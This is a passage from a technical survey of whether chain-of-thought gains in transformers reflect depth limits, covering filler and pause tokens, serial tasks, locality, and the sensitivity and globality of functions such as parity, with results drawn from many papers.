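| Steps | Direct | Written | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 19 |
| 2 | 64% | 98% | 34 |
| 3 | 51% | 97% | 46 |
| 5 | 33% | 95% | 62 |
| 7 | 21% | 93% | 72 |

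Direct accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.21 while written accuracy stays nearly flat, so the gain almost quadruples. In the stronger argument, this pattern is a sign of a depth limit, but the calculation does not include one.

The formula doesn't fit the benchmark results exactly. On MATH, direct accuracy falls more slowly at high step counts than a fixed error rate would imply. On GSM8K, it stays level up to three steps and then drops by two-thirds, which looks more like a model reaching a limit. However, Kurtulush didn't hold the difficulty of each step constant, so the longer problems may also have larger numbers or harder wording.

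Noise can also produce a level stretch followed by a drop. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. They found that independent errors described the results poorly. In their alternative model, small errors in attention build up over the length of the task, and the output is wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

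1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

With r = 0.01, this gives 98% at length 5, 63% at length 10 and 22% at length 20. These three numbers alone could easily be mistaken for a limit of about ten steps. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula fits very well on most tasks, deviates systematically on some and fails completely in one case. Their models wrote chains of thought throughout, so they could add serial steps as needed, but accuracy still fell with length. It isn't known whether the same formula describes direct answers.

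A better baseline comes from measuring the model's accuracy on each part of a problem separately. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joins pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other, and takes the product of a model's two separate accuracies as its expected score. Researchers could apply the same method to direct answers. Ordinary errors would be enough to explain the decline if the score were close to the product. A much lower score would mean that something goes wrong when the model has to do both parts in one pass, although the cause could be trouble passing the result from one part to the other rather than a lack of layers.

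### Whether the benchmarks are serial

Kurtulush classifies GSM8K and MATH as "P-complete". P-complete problems are the hardest in P, in that a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The term applies only to problems whose inputs can grow without limit, but GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. Any finite collection of problems is in TC0, because a shallow circuit could store all the answers, so the benchmark itself cannot be P-complete. The label must refer to a hypothetical version of it with ever longer problems.

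Even that version might not be serial. Suppose every step multiplies the running total by a given number and then adds another. "Times 3, plus 2" followed by "times 4, plus 1" is the same as "times 12, plus 9", so neighbouring steps can be merged in pairs, as with permutations, and eight steps take three rounds. Other word problems may have no such shortcut, but we can't identify them by counting steps. The study's finer labels are also doubtful. When Kurtulush had another language model classify individual questions by the kind of computation they involve, its agreement with the assigned labels was 0.29, against a target of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

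He and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using tasks whose serial demand is known. They described an object that starts in one of 60 orientations, listed the rotations to apply, and asked Qwen3 models for the final orientation. The prompt stated what each rotation does to every orientation. In one version the rotations combine like even permutations of five objects, which probably no shallow circuit can handle for long lists. In another they combine like addition on a 60-hour clock, which is easy to parallelize. Without written steps, every model scored at most 3% on both versions, even with only four rotations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model reached 62% on four rotations in the serial version. The models probably didn't fail for lack of layers, because four rotations can be combined in two rounds and the models did just as badly on the version that isn't serial.

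He and colleagues found something similar in their small transformers. When they erased the steps that a model had learned to write, its accuracy fell to chance, including on the clock task. Yet models trained to answer the clock task directly solved it perfectly at 128 items, so the task itself didn't require written steps. The first models lost accuracy because of how they had learned to do it.

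This affects how to read their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, where erasing the chain of thought lowered four reasoning models' scores by 52 to 60 points. He and colleagues proved that if no shallow circuit can exceed a certain accuracy on a task, a transformer without its chain can't exceed it either. So a model that is highly accurate on a serial task with its chain must lose many points without it, but a large loss doesn't show that the task is serial. They say the accuracy limit for shallow circuits on MATH-500 is unknown.

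### Long proofs

If gains grew with serial demand, they would be largest on the tasks with the longest solutions. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found the opposite in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "implies". Their models had to decide whether a statement is always true, either directly or after writing a proof. They trained the models on statements with short proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. Tong and colleagues call a family of problems deep if its proofs have many steps, and broad if it contains many different statements of a given size. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion for the pigeonhole problems.

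| Family | Shape | Direct | With proof | Proof runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | Broad | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "implies" | Broad | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Finding a statement in a list | Narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Pigeonhole problems ask whether some hole must hold two pigeons, and their proofs can be exponentially long. Writing a proof lowered the model's score on these problems by 47 points, mainly because it never reached an answer in about half of its attempts. When it did finish, it was right about 72% of the time, still below its score when answering directly. A long solution lets the model compute more but also gives it more chances to make a mistake or never finish, so a small gain, or even a loss, doesn't show that a task needs few serial steps.

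The extra training on proofs doesn't explain the pattern either. Tong and colleagues took models that had already learned to write proofs, then trained one copy to answer directly and another to keep writing proofs. In the family with all connectives, the copies that wrote proofs had a median accuracy of 82%, against 69% for those that answered directly. On pigeonhole problems, with a much smaller model, the median was 2% with proofs and 48% with direct answers. They had only four or five runs of each kind, and the results varied a lot between runs.

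These experiments don't rule out a depth limit, because proof length isn't the same as serial depth. Tong and colleagues count the steps of a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. That procedure finds a statement in a list by trying the entries in turn, but attention can compare the statement with all of them at once. Direct answers were also highly accurate in every family when the proofs were no longer than those in training, so the models' difficulty was in extending what they had learned to longer problems.

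The largest gain, 42 points on statements that use only "implies", probably arose because writing a proof first made the models rely less on how common each answer had been in training. Of the statements of this kind, 99% were true in the training set but 86% were false in the test set. Models that answered directly recognised 91% of the true statements and only 27% of the false ones, which suggests that they had mostly learned to answer "true". Among the runs that gave an answer, models that wrote a proof first recognised 80% of the false statements.

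## Extra positions without extra serial steps: filler tokens

### More room at the same depth

A chain of thought gives a model more positions to compute in and more serial steps. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, add only the positions. They come between the question and the answer and carry no information about the problem, but the model still processes them like any other tokens.

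With filler tokens, the longest path is still L layers, as with a direct answer. The filler is known in advance, so the network can process the question and all the filler in one pass. A six-layer network that answers the eight-bit parity problem directly has nine positions and computes 54 vectors, one per position and layer. With 91 dots it has 100 positions and computes 600 vectors, but none of them is more than six layers from the input. The limit is the same if the model writes the dots itself, because a token that is always a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

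*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains why a polynomial number of filler tokens keeps a transformer within TC0. If the constant-depth circuit that simulates the transformer has n³ gates for n tokens, adding n² filler tokens increases its size to about n⁶ gates, which is still polynomial, and makes it no deeper. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, filler can't enable a fixed-depth transformer to compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations.

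Filler tokens can still let transformers solve more problems within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that idealised transformers of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if they have polynomially many filler tokens. Their construction assigns a different combination of input positions to each filler token. For example, a transformer could check whether any three of twelve numbers add up to zero by using 12³ = 1,728 filler tokens, one for every ordered triple. Each token would retrieve its three numbers and test their sum, and a final attention step would check whether any test had succeeded. Li and colleagues had reached the same class by widening the vectors instead, so in theory extra positions can replace extra width.

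Filler tokens can't replace extra layers. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved this for constant precision, where polynomial filler gives transformers exactly the power of AC0. For any fixed number of layers, some deeper transformer with filler can solve problems that no transformer with that many layers can solve, even with any polynomial amount of filler. London and Kanade also proved that constant-precision transformers without filler can't solve everything in AC0, provided the network may differ for each input length. They couldn't prove the corresponding result for logarithmic precision, because too little is known about the minimum size of TC0 circuits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results hold across many versions of the idealised transformer, and that precision and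 depth are the choices that matter most.

### Three numbers that add up to zero

Pfau and colleagues looked for a task on which a small transformer would need filler. In their 3SUM task, the model receives a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit place. For example, 75, 22 and 13 form such a triple, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. A list of 12 strings has 220 triples but only 66 pairs. A model can add each pair and then look for a third string that cancels the sum. No pair's sum depends on another's, so filler positions can compute all the sums at once. One layer can add the pairs, a second can look for matches, and a third can collect the result at the answer position.

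The filler model was a four-layer Llama with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of its training examples had dots between the problem and the answer, and the other half had a written solution that listed the pair sums. The comparison model was trained only on direct answers, but for five times as many steps. Both models learned the task for lists of six three-digit strings. For lists of twelve, the filler model was still 100% accurate, while the comparison model was 66% accurate, which is close to guessing on this data.

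The model was 100% accurate both with filler and when it wrote out the pair sums. If Pfau and colleagues had compared only direct answers with written steps, the rise from 66% to 100% would have looked like evidence that four layers were too few. But the model with filler used the same four layers and had no written steps to read back, so four layers were enough.

To check that the network used the dots, they froze everything except the final attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number. In a model trained on a version of the task easy enough to answer directly, 2% of the dots were enough.

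The reason the direct model failed is less clear. Pfau and colleagues interpret the gap as a limit on expressivity, but they also cite an estimate that a transformer with only 10 million parameters could in principle solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 elements. They consider this estimate unrealistic because it ignores the difficulty of learning. If learning is the obstacle, weights that directly solve 3SUM for lists of twelve may exist, and training may have failed to find them.

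Extra positions alone were not enough for the model to learn the task. When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on filler examples with lists of fourteen, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than for direct answers. They also replaced the list of pair sums with a serial solution, which checks a triple's next digit only if the previous one came to zero. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these solutions and filler examples didn't learn to use the filler. The ninth run was over 95% accurate on lists of ten, but still 93% accurate with only a tenth of the filler. Filler seems to help only if the model has learned a method whose parts can run in parallel.

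Part of the 3SUM gap may therefore come from the written solutions, which the comparison model never saw. Pfau and colleagues checked for this in a second task, 2SUM-Transform. The model must count the pairs that add up to zero, but first a random shift changes every digit, and only the last token of the problem identifies which of ten shifts it was. The positions that hold the numbers come before this token, so they can't undo the shift. The filler repeats the shifted numbers with dots in between. The best of five runs reached these accuracies:

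| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Direct answer | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler tokens produced about 90% of the gain that written steps did. Adding written solutions to the direct model's training data made the model worse, so extra labels without extra positions don't explain the gain on this task.

### Pause tokens and the first null results

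In 2023, Goyal and colleagues reported gains from filler after pretraining a language model with up to 50 "pause tokens" before its response. According to London and Kanade, this raised scores on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding the pause tokens only in later training gave mixed results.

Models without such training seemed unable to use filler. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with dots and found no improvement over direct answers. Wei and colleagues had found the same when they prompted a model to write dots instead of steps, and Pfau and colleagues mention similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues also warn that the null results might reflect the choice of tasks or the size of the models, so the results may not show that extra positions contribute nothing to chain-of-thought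 gains.

London and Kanade suggested that one reason pauses could help is that every pause token comes after the question and can attend to all of it, whereas only the last token of the question can. They tested this on parity, which a two-layer network can compute by counting in parallel. The first pause token computes whether the string contains at least one 1, the second whether it contains at least two, and so on. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, the first five answers are yes (1) and the last three are no (0). Alternately adding and subtracting them gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is the parity.

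Their two-layer transformers never did better than guessing when trained on final answers alone. With intermediate labels added, an ordinary model without pause tokens fell to guessing by 100 bits. A model in which every position could see the whole string was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and an ordinary model with one pause token per bit did even better. However, the models with pauses or full visibility learned the yes-or-no counts, while the ordinary model without pauses had to learn running parities because its earlier positions couldn't see the whole string. Because the labels differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra positions.

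### Filler in models that never trained on it

By 2025 some language models could use filler without special training, but the effect was uneven. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, dots and other characters just before the word "Answer:". Their accuracies on ARC-Challenge with added spaces, in percent, were:

| Model | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces |
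|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 42.7 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 78.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 92.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 |

Only the smallest model gained much. Jang and colleagues suggest that the extra space makes up for its small parameter count, although the two Qwen models also had little room to improve. Very long filler reduced accuracy. With 2,048 spaces, the largest model's accuracy fell to 37%, presumably because such text is rare in training.

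Larger models gave clearer results. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt with overturning the earlier view that ordinary language models can't use filler. In December 2025, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems. The prompt included ten solved examples in the same format, and the model had to answer immediately. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well.

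Repeating the problem five times also raised accuracy to 51%. Repeats aren't strictly filler, because they carry information about the problem, though none of it is new. They let every word of a later copy attend to the whole problem. Merrill and Sabharwal used a similar device to prove that an ordinary L-layer transformer can imitate one in which every position sees the entire text, if it is given L blocks of blank tokens, each as long as the input. Repeats helped weaker models more reliably than filler did, possibly because using blank positions is harder to learn.

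One might object that the filler has nothing to do with computation and simply changes the prompt, for example by suggesting that the problem is hard and that the model should take care. Greenblatt tested this by rewording the instructions:

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
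| Filler without any description | 50.4% |
| No filler, but the prompt promises it | 45.8% |

The gain depended on the filler being present and hardly at all on what the prompt called it, but the filler's content may still matter. Brauer and colleagues compared ordered filler, such as the alphabet, with the same symbols scrambled. On a task that adds a number to a remembered fact, ordered filler or dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 54% to about 72%. Scrambled filler levelled off about 10 points lower, although it supplied just as many positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise reports that the best filler differs between models. It doesn't attribute the gain to extra computation alone, because inserting tokens also changes the positions of other tokens and the pattern of attention.

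### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues found their largest gain on small systems of equations. A typical problem includes the definitions ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, along with some irrelevant ones, and the model has to find 3da − 79. This requires computing 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems without filler and 61% with it. On a slightly easier version, filler raised the score of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, from 18% to 36%.

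It is surprising that filler helps here, because each value depends on the one before. But the chain is only four operations long and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so the network could plausibly compute it in one pass. Irrelevant definitions also add other work, such as finding the right variable. Extra positions could help by spreading this work out, even if they can't add serial steps.

Brauer and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the networks, first by measuring attention. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3 went to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question, so information seems to travel from the question through the filler to the answer.

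They then decoded the vectors at the filler positions with a "logit lens", which applies the network's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which token the vector most resembles. The value of the middle variable (81 in the example) was among the two strongest numbers in 82% of the problems that the model solved. On another task, which adds the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared in early filler positions, the second in later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a problem wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum was missing.

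The comparison with written steps is the most relevant to serial depth. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations directly, each successive value appeared in a later layer at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore looked like the ordinary single pass spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye on one task, and they don't claim it proves that the algorithms are different.

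Decoding shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Brauer and colleagues tested this more directly with pairs of problems that had the same arithmetic but different middle values. They ran both problems, then copied the keys and values (the stored vectors that attention reads) at 100 filler positions from one run into the other. This changed the answer in 35% of 409 pairs, and in 6% of the pairs the model gave exactly the other problem's answer. That answer also rose from about 236th to about 15th place among the model's candidates for the next token. If the filler were only a general cue that improved performance, copying it from another problem would not move the model towards that problem's answer. However, the model rarely switched completely to the other answer, so the filler probably carries only part of the computation.

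These results also matter for oversight, because a reader who sees only dots can't tell how the model reached its answer. Someone with access to the model's internal vectors, however, can recover much of the computation, at least on tasks with simple intermediate values.

Filler helped one large model, Qwen 3 with 480 billion parameters, only slightly on questions about letters in names (from 43% to 47%) and didn't help it on the addition tasks. Filler placed before the question didn't help with any of these tasks. The network can't start computing the answer at those positions because it hasn't processed the question yet, so this result fits the explanation that filler helps by giving the network extra positions for computation.

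### One long chain against many short ones

Filler tokens add positions without lengthening the longest serial path. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the total number of tokens fixed and varies how many of them can build on one another, by comparing one long chain of thought with many short ones generated independently. Like filler, the short chains add parallel work, since no chain can read another's results.

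Their task uses a network with two disconnected parts. The model receives the connections in random order and must say which of two target nodes is connected to a given start node. Assuming the conjecture that TC0 circuits can't decide such questions, they proved that one chain of polynomial length is enough, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing on some problems. The reasoning resembles the argument about filler tokens. Each short chain fits into a constant-depth circuit, and a single majority gate can count all the votes.

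Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers on networks with a series of junctions. At each junction the model can take a short route, a long route or a dead end. A model that learned to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, solved every problem with five stages. A model trained on the same number of tokens, but only on shortest paths, found a valid path in 0.0% of its attempts. It couldn't tell in advance which branch was right, so its success rate followed that of a random walk:

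1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

where d is the number of stages. For five stages this is 1 in 768, so one would need about 530 independent attempts for an even chance of a single success.

They also took the model that writes full searches, capped the length of its chains and let it try repeatedly. For any fixed total number of tokens, fewer but longer chains did better. So the number of tokens alone can't explain the gain from a long chain on this task.

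However, the scoring favours long chains. An attempt counted as a success only if it listed a connected route to one of the targets, and if no attempt did, a coin flip decided the answer. A chain that stopped before reaching a target therefore failed, whatever the network had worked out internally. Mirtaheri and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of three language models with 32 billion parameters by taking a majority vote over the models' answers. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens per chain to do better than guessing, and extra votes helped only after that. They spent many of those tokens describing their approach, so the thousand tokens don't measure how many serial steps the problem requires. Once the chains were long enough, more votes were a better use of tokens than longer chains.

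A long chain provides more serial computation than many short ones, but it also lets the model take each small step from a result it has already written. Holding the number of tokens constant doesn't separate these two advantages, so the experiment supports the value of building on earlier steps more directly than it supports a limit on depth.

### Reading a filler result

If a model fails a problem when answering directly but solves it with filler tokens, and not by a lucky guess, it has enough layers for that problem. Filler doesn't lengthen the longest serial path, so the direct failure must have had another cause. Solving the same problem with written steps is therefore not evidence of a depth limit. For DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations, this applies to at least 30% of the problems.

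Average scores can hide such cases. When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two atomic numbers, filler raised accuracy by only three percentage points, but counting filler turned 9% of all answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned some right answers wrong. Researchers who want to know which failures are due to depth should therefore compare answers problem by problem.

Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, 45 points more than when it answered directly. Filler closed only 6 points of that gap. The other 39 could come from the extra serial steps that written reasoning provides, but also from breaking the problem into smaller steps or working in a more familiar way. The model may also not have learned to use extra positions that contain no reasoning text. Adding more filler doesn't show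 which explanation is right, since very long filler often lowers accuracy.

The absence of any gain is weaker evidence. The model may have too few layers, but it may also never have learned to use filler, the task may offer nothing to do in parallel, or the filler may disrupt the prompt. In the 3SUM experiment, models trained on filler alone gained nothing, even though four layers and the dots were demonstrably enough for the task. To continue the earlier example, suppose we start with a 30% probability of a depth limit. If we expect no filler gain with probability 0.95 under a depth limit and 0.70 otherwise, observing none raises the probability of a limit only to 37%. These numbers are again illustrative, but the 0.70, the chance of seeing no gain without a depth limit, should be high for any model that hasn't shown elsewhere that it can use filler. A null result is stronger evidence if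 the same model, with the same filler, improves on a parallel task of similar difficulty.

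## Locality: making each prediction depend on less

With filler tokens, a model still has to get from the question to the answer in one prediction. A chain of thought replaces that prediction with several smaller ones, which may be easier to learn because each is more local. A prediction is statistically local if the things it connects often appear together in the training data, and functionally local if its result depends on only a few inputs.

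A prediction can be local in one sense and not in the other. The climate of France's capital depends on a single input, the country, but few texts mention France together with the climate of Paris. In the parity task, every training example shows all the bits next to the answer, but the answer depends on every bit.

### Facts that seldom appear together

The climate example comes from Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*. They proposed that chain of thought helps language models because most documents cover a few closely related topics. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can rely on two familiar links instead of one rare one. If A affects C only through B, then

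P(C | A) = Σ_B P(B | A) × P(C | B)

A model that has seen A with B and B with C can learn both terms on the right, even if it has never seen A with C.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that predicting through intermediate variables helps when the variables form a chain and the model sees only neighbouring pairs. They assume that training pulls every prediction partway towards a uniform guess. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and B matches A and C matches B with probability 0.95 each. Suppose also that the model's estimate for each link is a weighted average of the true probability (80%) and a coin flip (20%). If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91. The model has no data on A and C together, so its direct answer is 0.5. Its estimate for each link is 0.86, so going through B gives 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. They call this advantage of stepwise over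 direct prediction the reasoning gap. Their proof considers the best of all possible probability distributions, whether or not a network of a given depth could compute it, so a model with unlimited layers would have the same gap.

They then tested transformers on Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which. Each of their ten networks had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1. They generated a million training samples per network, each listing the values of some of the variables in random order. In the local condition, a sample covered one variable and those within a random distance of it in the network, with a fifth of them randomly left out. In the fully observed condition, it covered nearly all the variables. In a third condition, the values came from one network but the neighbourhoods came from another, so the variables in a sample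 often had little influence on each other.

For each network, Prystawski and colleagues picked 50 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked. They randomly chose 25 of these pairs and made sure that the two variables never appeared in the same sample. A ten-layer transformer then had to estimate the probability of one variable given the other, in one of four ways:

- It predicted the target directly.
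- It first filled in the best intermediate variables, in order (scaffolded generation).
- It wrote variables of its own choice until it reached the target (free generation).
- It first filled in an equal number of irrelevant variables (negative scaffolding).

The last three used averages over ten attempts, because single attempts vary too much to be accurate.

After local training, scaffolded and free generation both did clearly better than direct prediction on the pairs of variables the model had never seen together. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, so the model could find useful steps by itself. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, even though there were as many of them as in the useful scaffold.

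The gap between direct prediction and free generation disappeared in three situations. With fully observed data, the two were almost equally accurate. With the wrong neighbourhoods, the model had no reliable links to chain, and its direct estimates stayed close to each value's overall frequency. After local training, the model needed no intermediate steps for the 25 related pairs it had sometimes seen together, and its mean squared error on these was only 0.003 to 0.004 when it answered directly.

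Because the pairs were chosen at random, the two halves should differ mainly in whether their variables had appeared together in training. The same ten-layer network answered one half accurately without intermediate steps, so the gain on the other half is poor evidence that the network was too shallow. A deeper model might learn to chain unfamiliar links internally more reliably, but that wouldn't show that ten layers are unable to express the answers.

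Steps can also reduce the training data needed when a model could learn to answer directly. A model trained locally and left to generate its own steps closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model trained on complete samples, with no pairs kept apart, needed more than three times as much training to answer as accurately without steps. However, these experiments used small artificial worlds, and Prystawski and colleagues consider their results most relevant to prompts that contain no worked examples.

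### Parity and sensitivity

Functional locality can explain why written steps help with parity, because each running parity depends on only two bits. Addition that starts from the last digit is local in the same way, since each digit of the sum depends on two digits and a carry. Statistical locality can't explain the gain on parity, because the bits and the answer always appear together.

A function's sensitivity on an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of a given length. Three simple functions differ widely:

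| Function | Sensitivity on 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 | Average, 8 bits | Average, 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 5 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Despite parity's high sensitivity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute it. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the minimum is two layers. One layer is too few because the average sensitivity of the functions it can compute grows hardly faster than √n. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose one-layer models learned parity only at particular lengths. David Chiang and Peter Cholak had already built a two-layer transformer for parity in 2022, but its position vectors depend on the total length of the input.

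Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer version with ordinary attention and position vectors that don't depend on the total length. It works whether or not positions can attend to later positions. The network computes a number that encodes how many ones the string contains, then uses it to direct attention to the position whose index equals that count. For 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 this is position five, where the network reads off that five is odd. If there are many ones, the network first splits the string into several strings with fewer ones, handles them in parallel and combines the results.

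Training often fails to find such a solution, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. If attention averages over n bits, flipping one of them changes the average by only 1/n, but for parity that flip must reverse the answer. The network must therefore amplify tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its entries and so magnifies differences when the spread is close to zero. Longer inputs need more amplification. A small change to the weights usually destroys this amplification, and the network then computes a much less sensitive function.

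To measure this, Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For functions whose output is −1 or 1, and for transformers whose vectors are wide compared with their depth, they proved that on very long inputs

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

where the small term shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity, the first term is 1. A squared change of 1 is what one would get by replacing every answer with 0, halfway between the two options. For majority and the first bit, the first term goes to zero, so the theorem predicts no such difficulty. Weights that compute parity therefore sit in a steep minimum, where the error is low but rises quickly in almost every direction. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, can easily miss such a place.

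They trained transformers on several functions at lengths from 4 to 30. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other functions. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. When the model wrote out running parities, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits. The sensitivity of each written step doesn't grow with input length, so the theorem doesn't imply a steep minimum.

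The theorem concerns very long inputs, covers only transformers in which every position sees the whole text, and describes the shape of the error surface rather than the course of training. The successful runs show that direct training on parity sometimes succeeds at moderate lengths.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at the sensitivity of individual strings instead of the average. They proved that, at sufficiently large lengths N, almost every setting of the weights gives a function with at least

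N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero, where D is the width of the vectors and L the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so the settings that compute it at all lengths, with a fixed margin of confidence, have zero volume. A random starting point will almost surely not be one of them.

But the same holds for the first-bit function, and the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained learned it reliably at moderate lengths. Zero volume alone therefore can't explain why training fails on parity. The bound may also apply only to long inputs. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, as in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the exponent is about 59. N^59 exceeds the number of N-bit strings until N reaches roughly 535, so the bound can't hold for shorter inputs.

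Neither result proves that written steps make parity easier to learn. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, tried to fill this gap with bounds on the error after training. Their bound grows linearly with the length of the string if the model writes running parities, and exponentially if it answers directly. These are upper limits for an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and low sharpness, so the exponential bound doesn't prove that direct answers must have high error. But training did become difficult quickly in their experiments. Their two-layer models with one attention head could learn functions built from parities of at most five bits, and the five-bit ones took many times longer than smaller ones.

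### How many tokens carry a clue

Sensitivity applies to strings of independent bits. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for any kind of data, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, give usable information about the answer. This information may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than an inverse power of the input's length. They conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow.

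Their main example is the cycle task. The model receives the connections of a network with 2n nodes and must say whether two given nodes are connected. The network is either one cycle of length 2n or two separate cycles of length n. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training updates, each on 512 new examples.

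When Abbe and colleagues mixed in easier examples with shorter cycles, the task became learnable at n = 7 without written steps, so the model was large enough to represent a solution. The easier examples lower the globality degree of the training data but don't change the network's depth.

They also proved that, under certain technical assumptions, training fails on a variant with one cycle or three. The theorem covers any transformer of polynomial size, including those with enough layers to express the task. A companion theorem shows that training also fails for models that write intermediate tokens without guidance on what to write, even though these models have the extra serial steps. Models trained on steps that follow the path from node to node learned the task easily. Such steps help because the model needs only about three tokens to predict each one.

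Globality also depends on how the examples are chosen. On random networks with 24 nodes and 24 connections, a model reached about 80% accuracy without intermediate steps. It had mostly learned to check whether the starting node had any outgoing connection and the target any incoming one, a rule that is about 82% accurate by itself. On networks where this local shortcut was useless, the model did no better than chance at the same question.

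Globality and sensitivity lead to different predictions about parity. The parity of a whole string has a very low globality degree because the frequency of each token determines the number of ones. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer could learn it by averaging all the bits and memorising the answer for each of the n + 1 possible averages. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that such a solution becomes fragile as n grows. The two views are compatible at 25 bits, where there are only 26 averages to tell apart.

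Both measures predict that half-parity, the parity of the first n/2 of n bits, will be hard. The total number of ones no longer determines the answer, and any n/2 − 1 of the relevant bits give no information about it, so the globality degree is n/2. Earlier proofs show that standard neural networks can't learn such problems efficiently. When the model writes out running parities as steps, the globality degree falls to 2, and Abbe and colleagues' transformers learned half-parity quickly at every size they tried, up to 200 of 400 bits.

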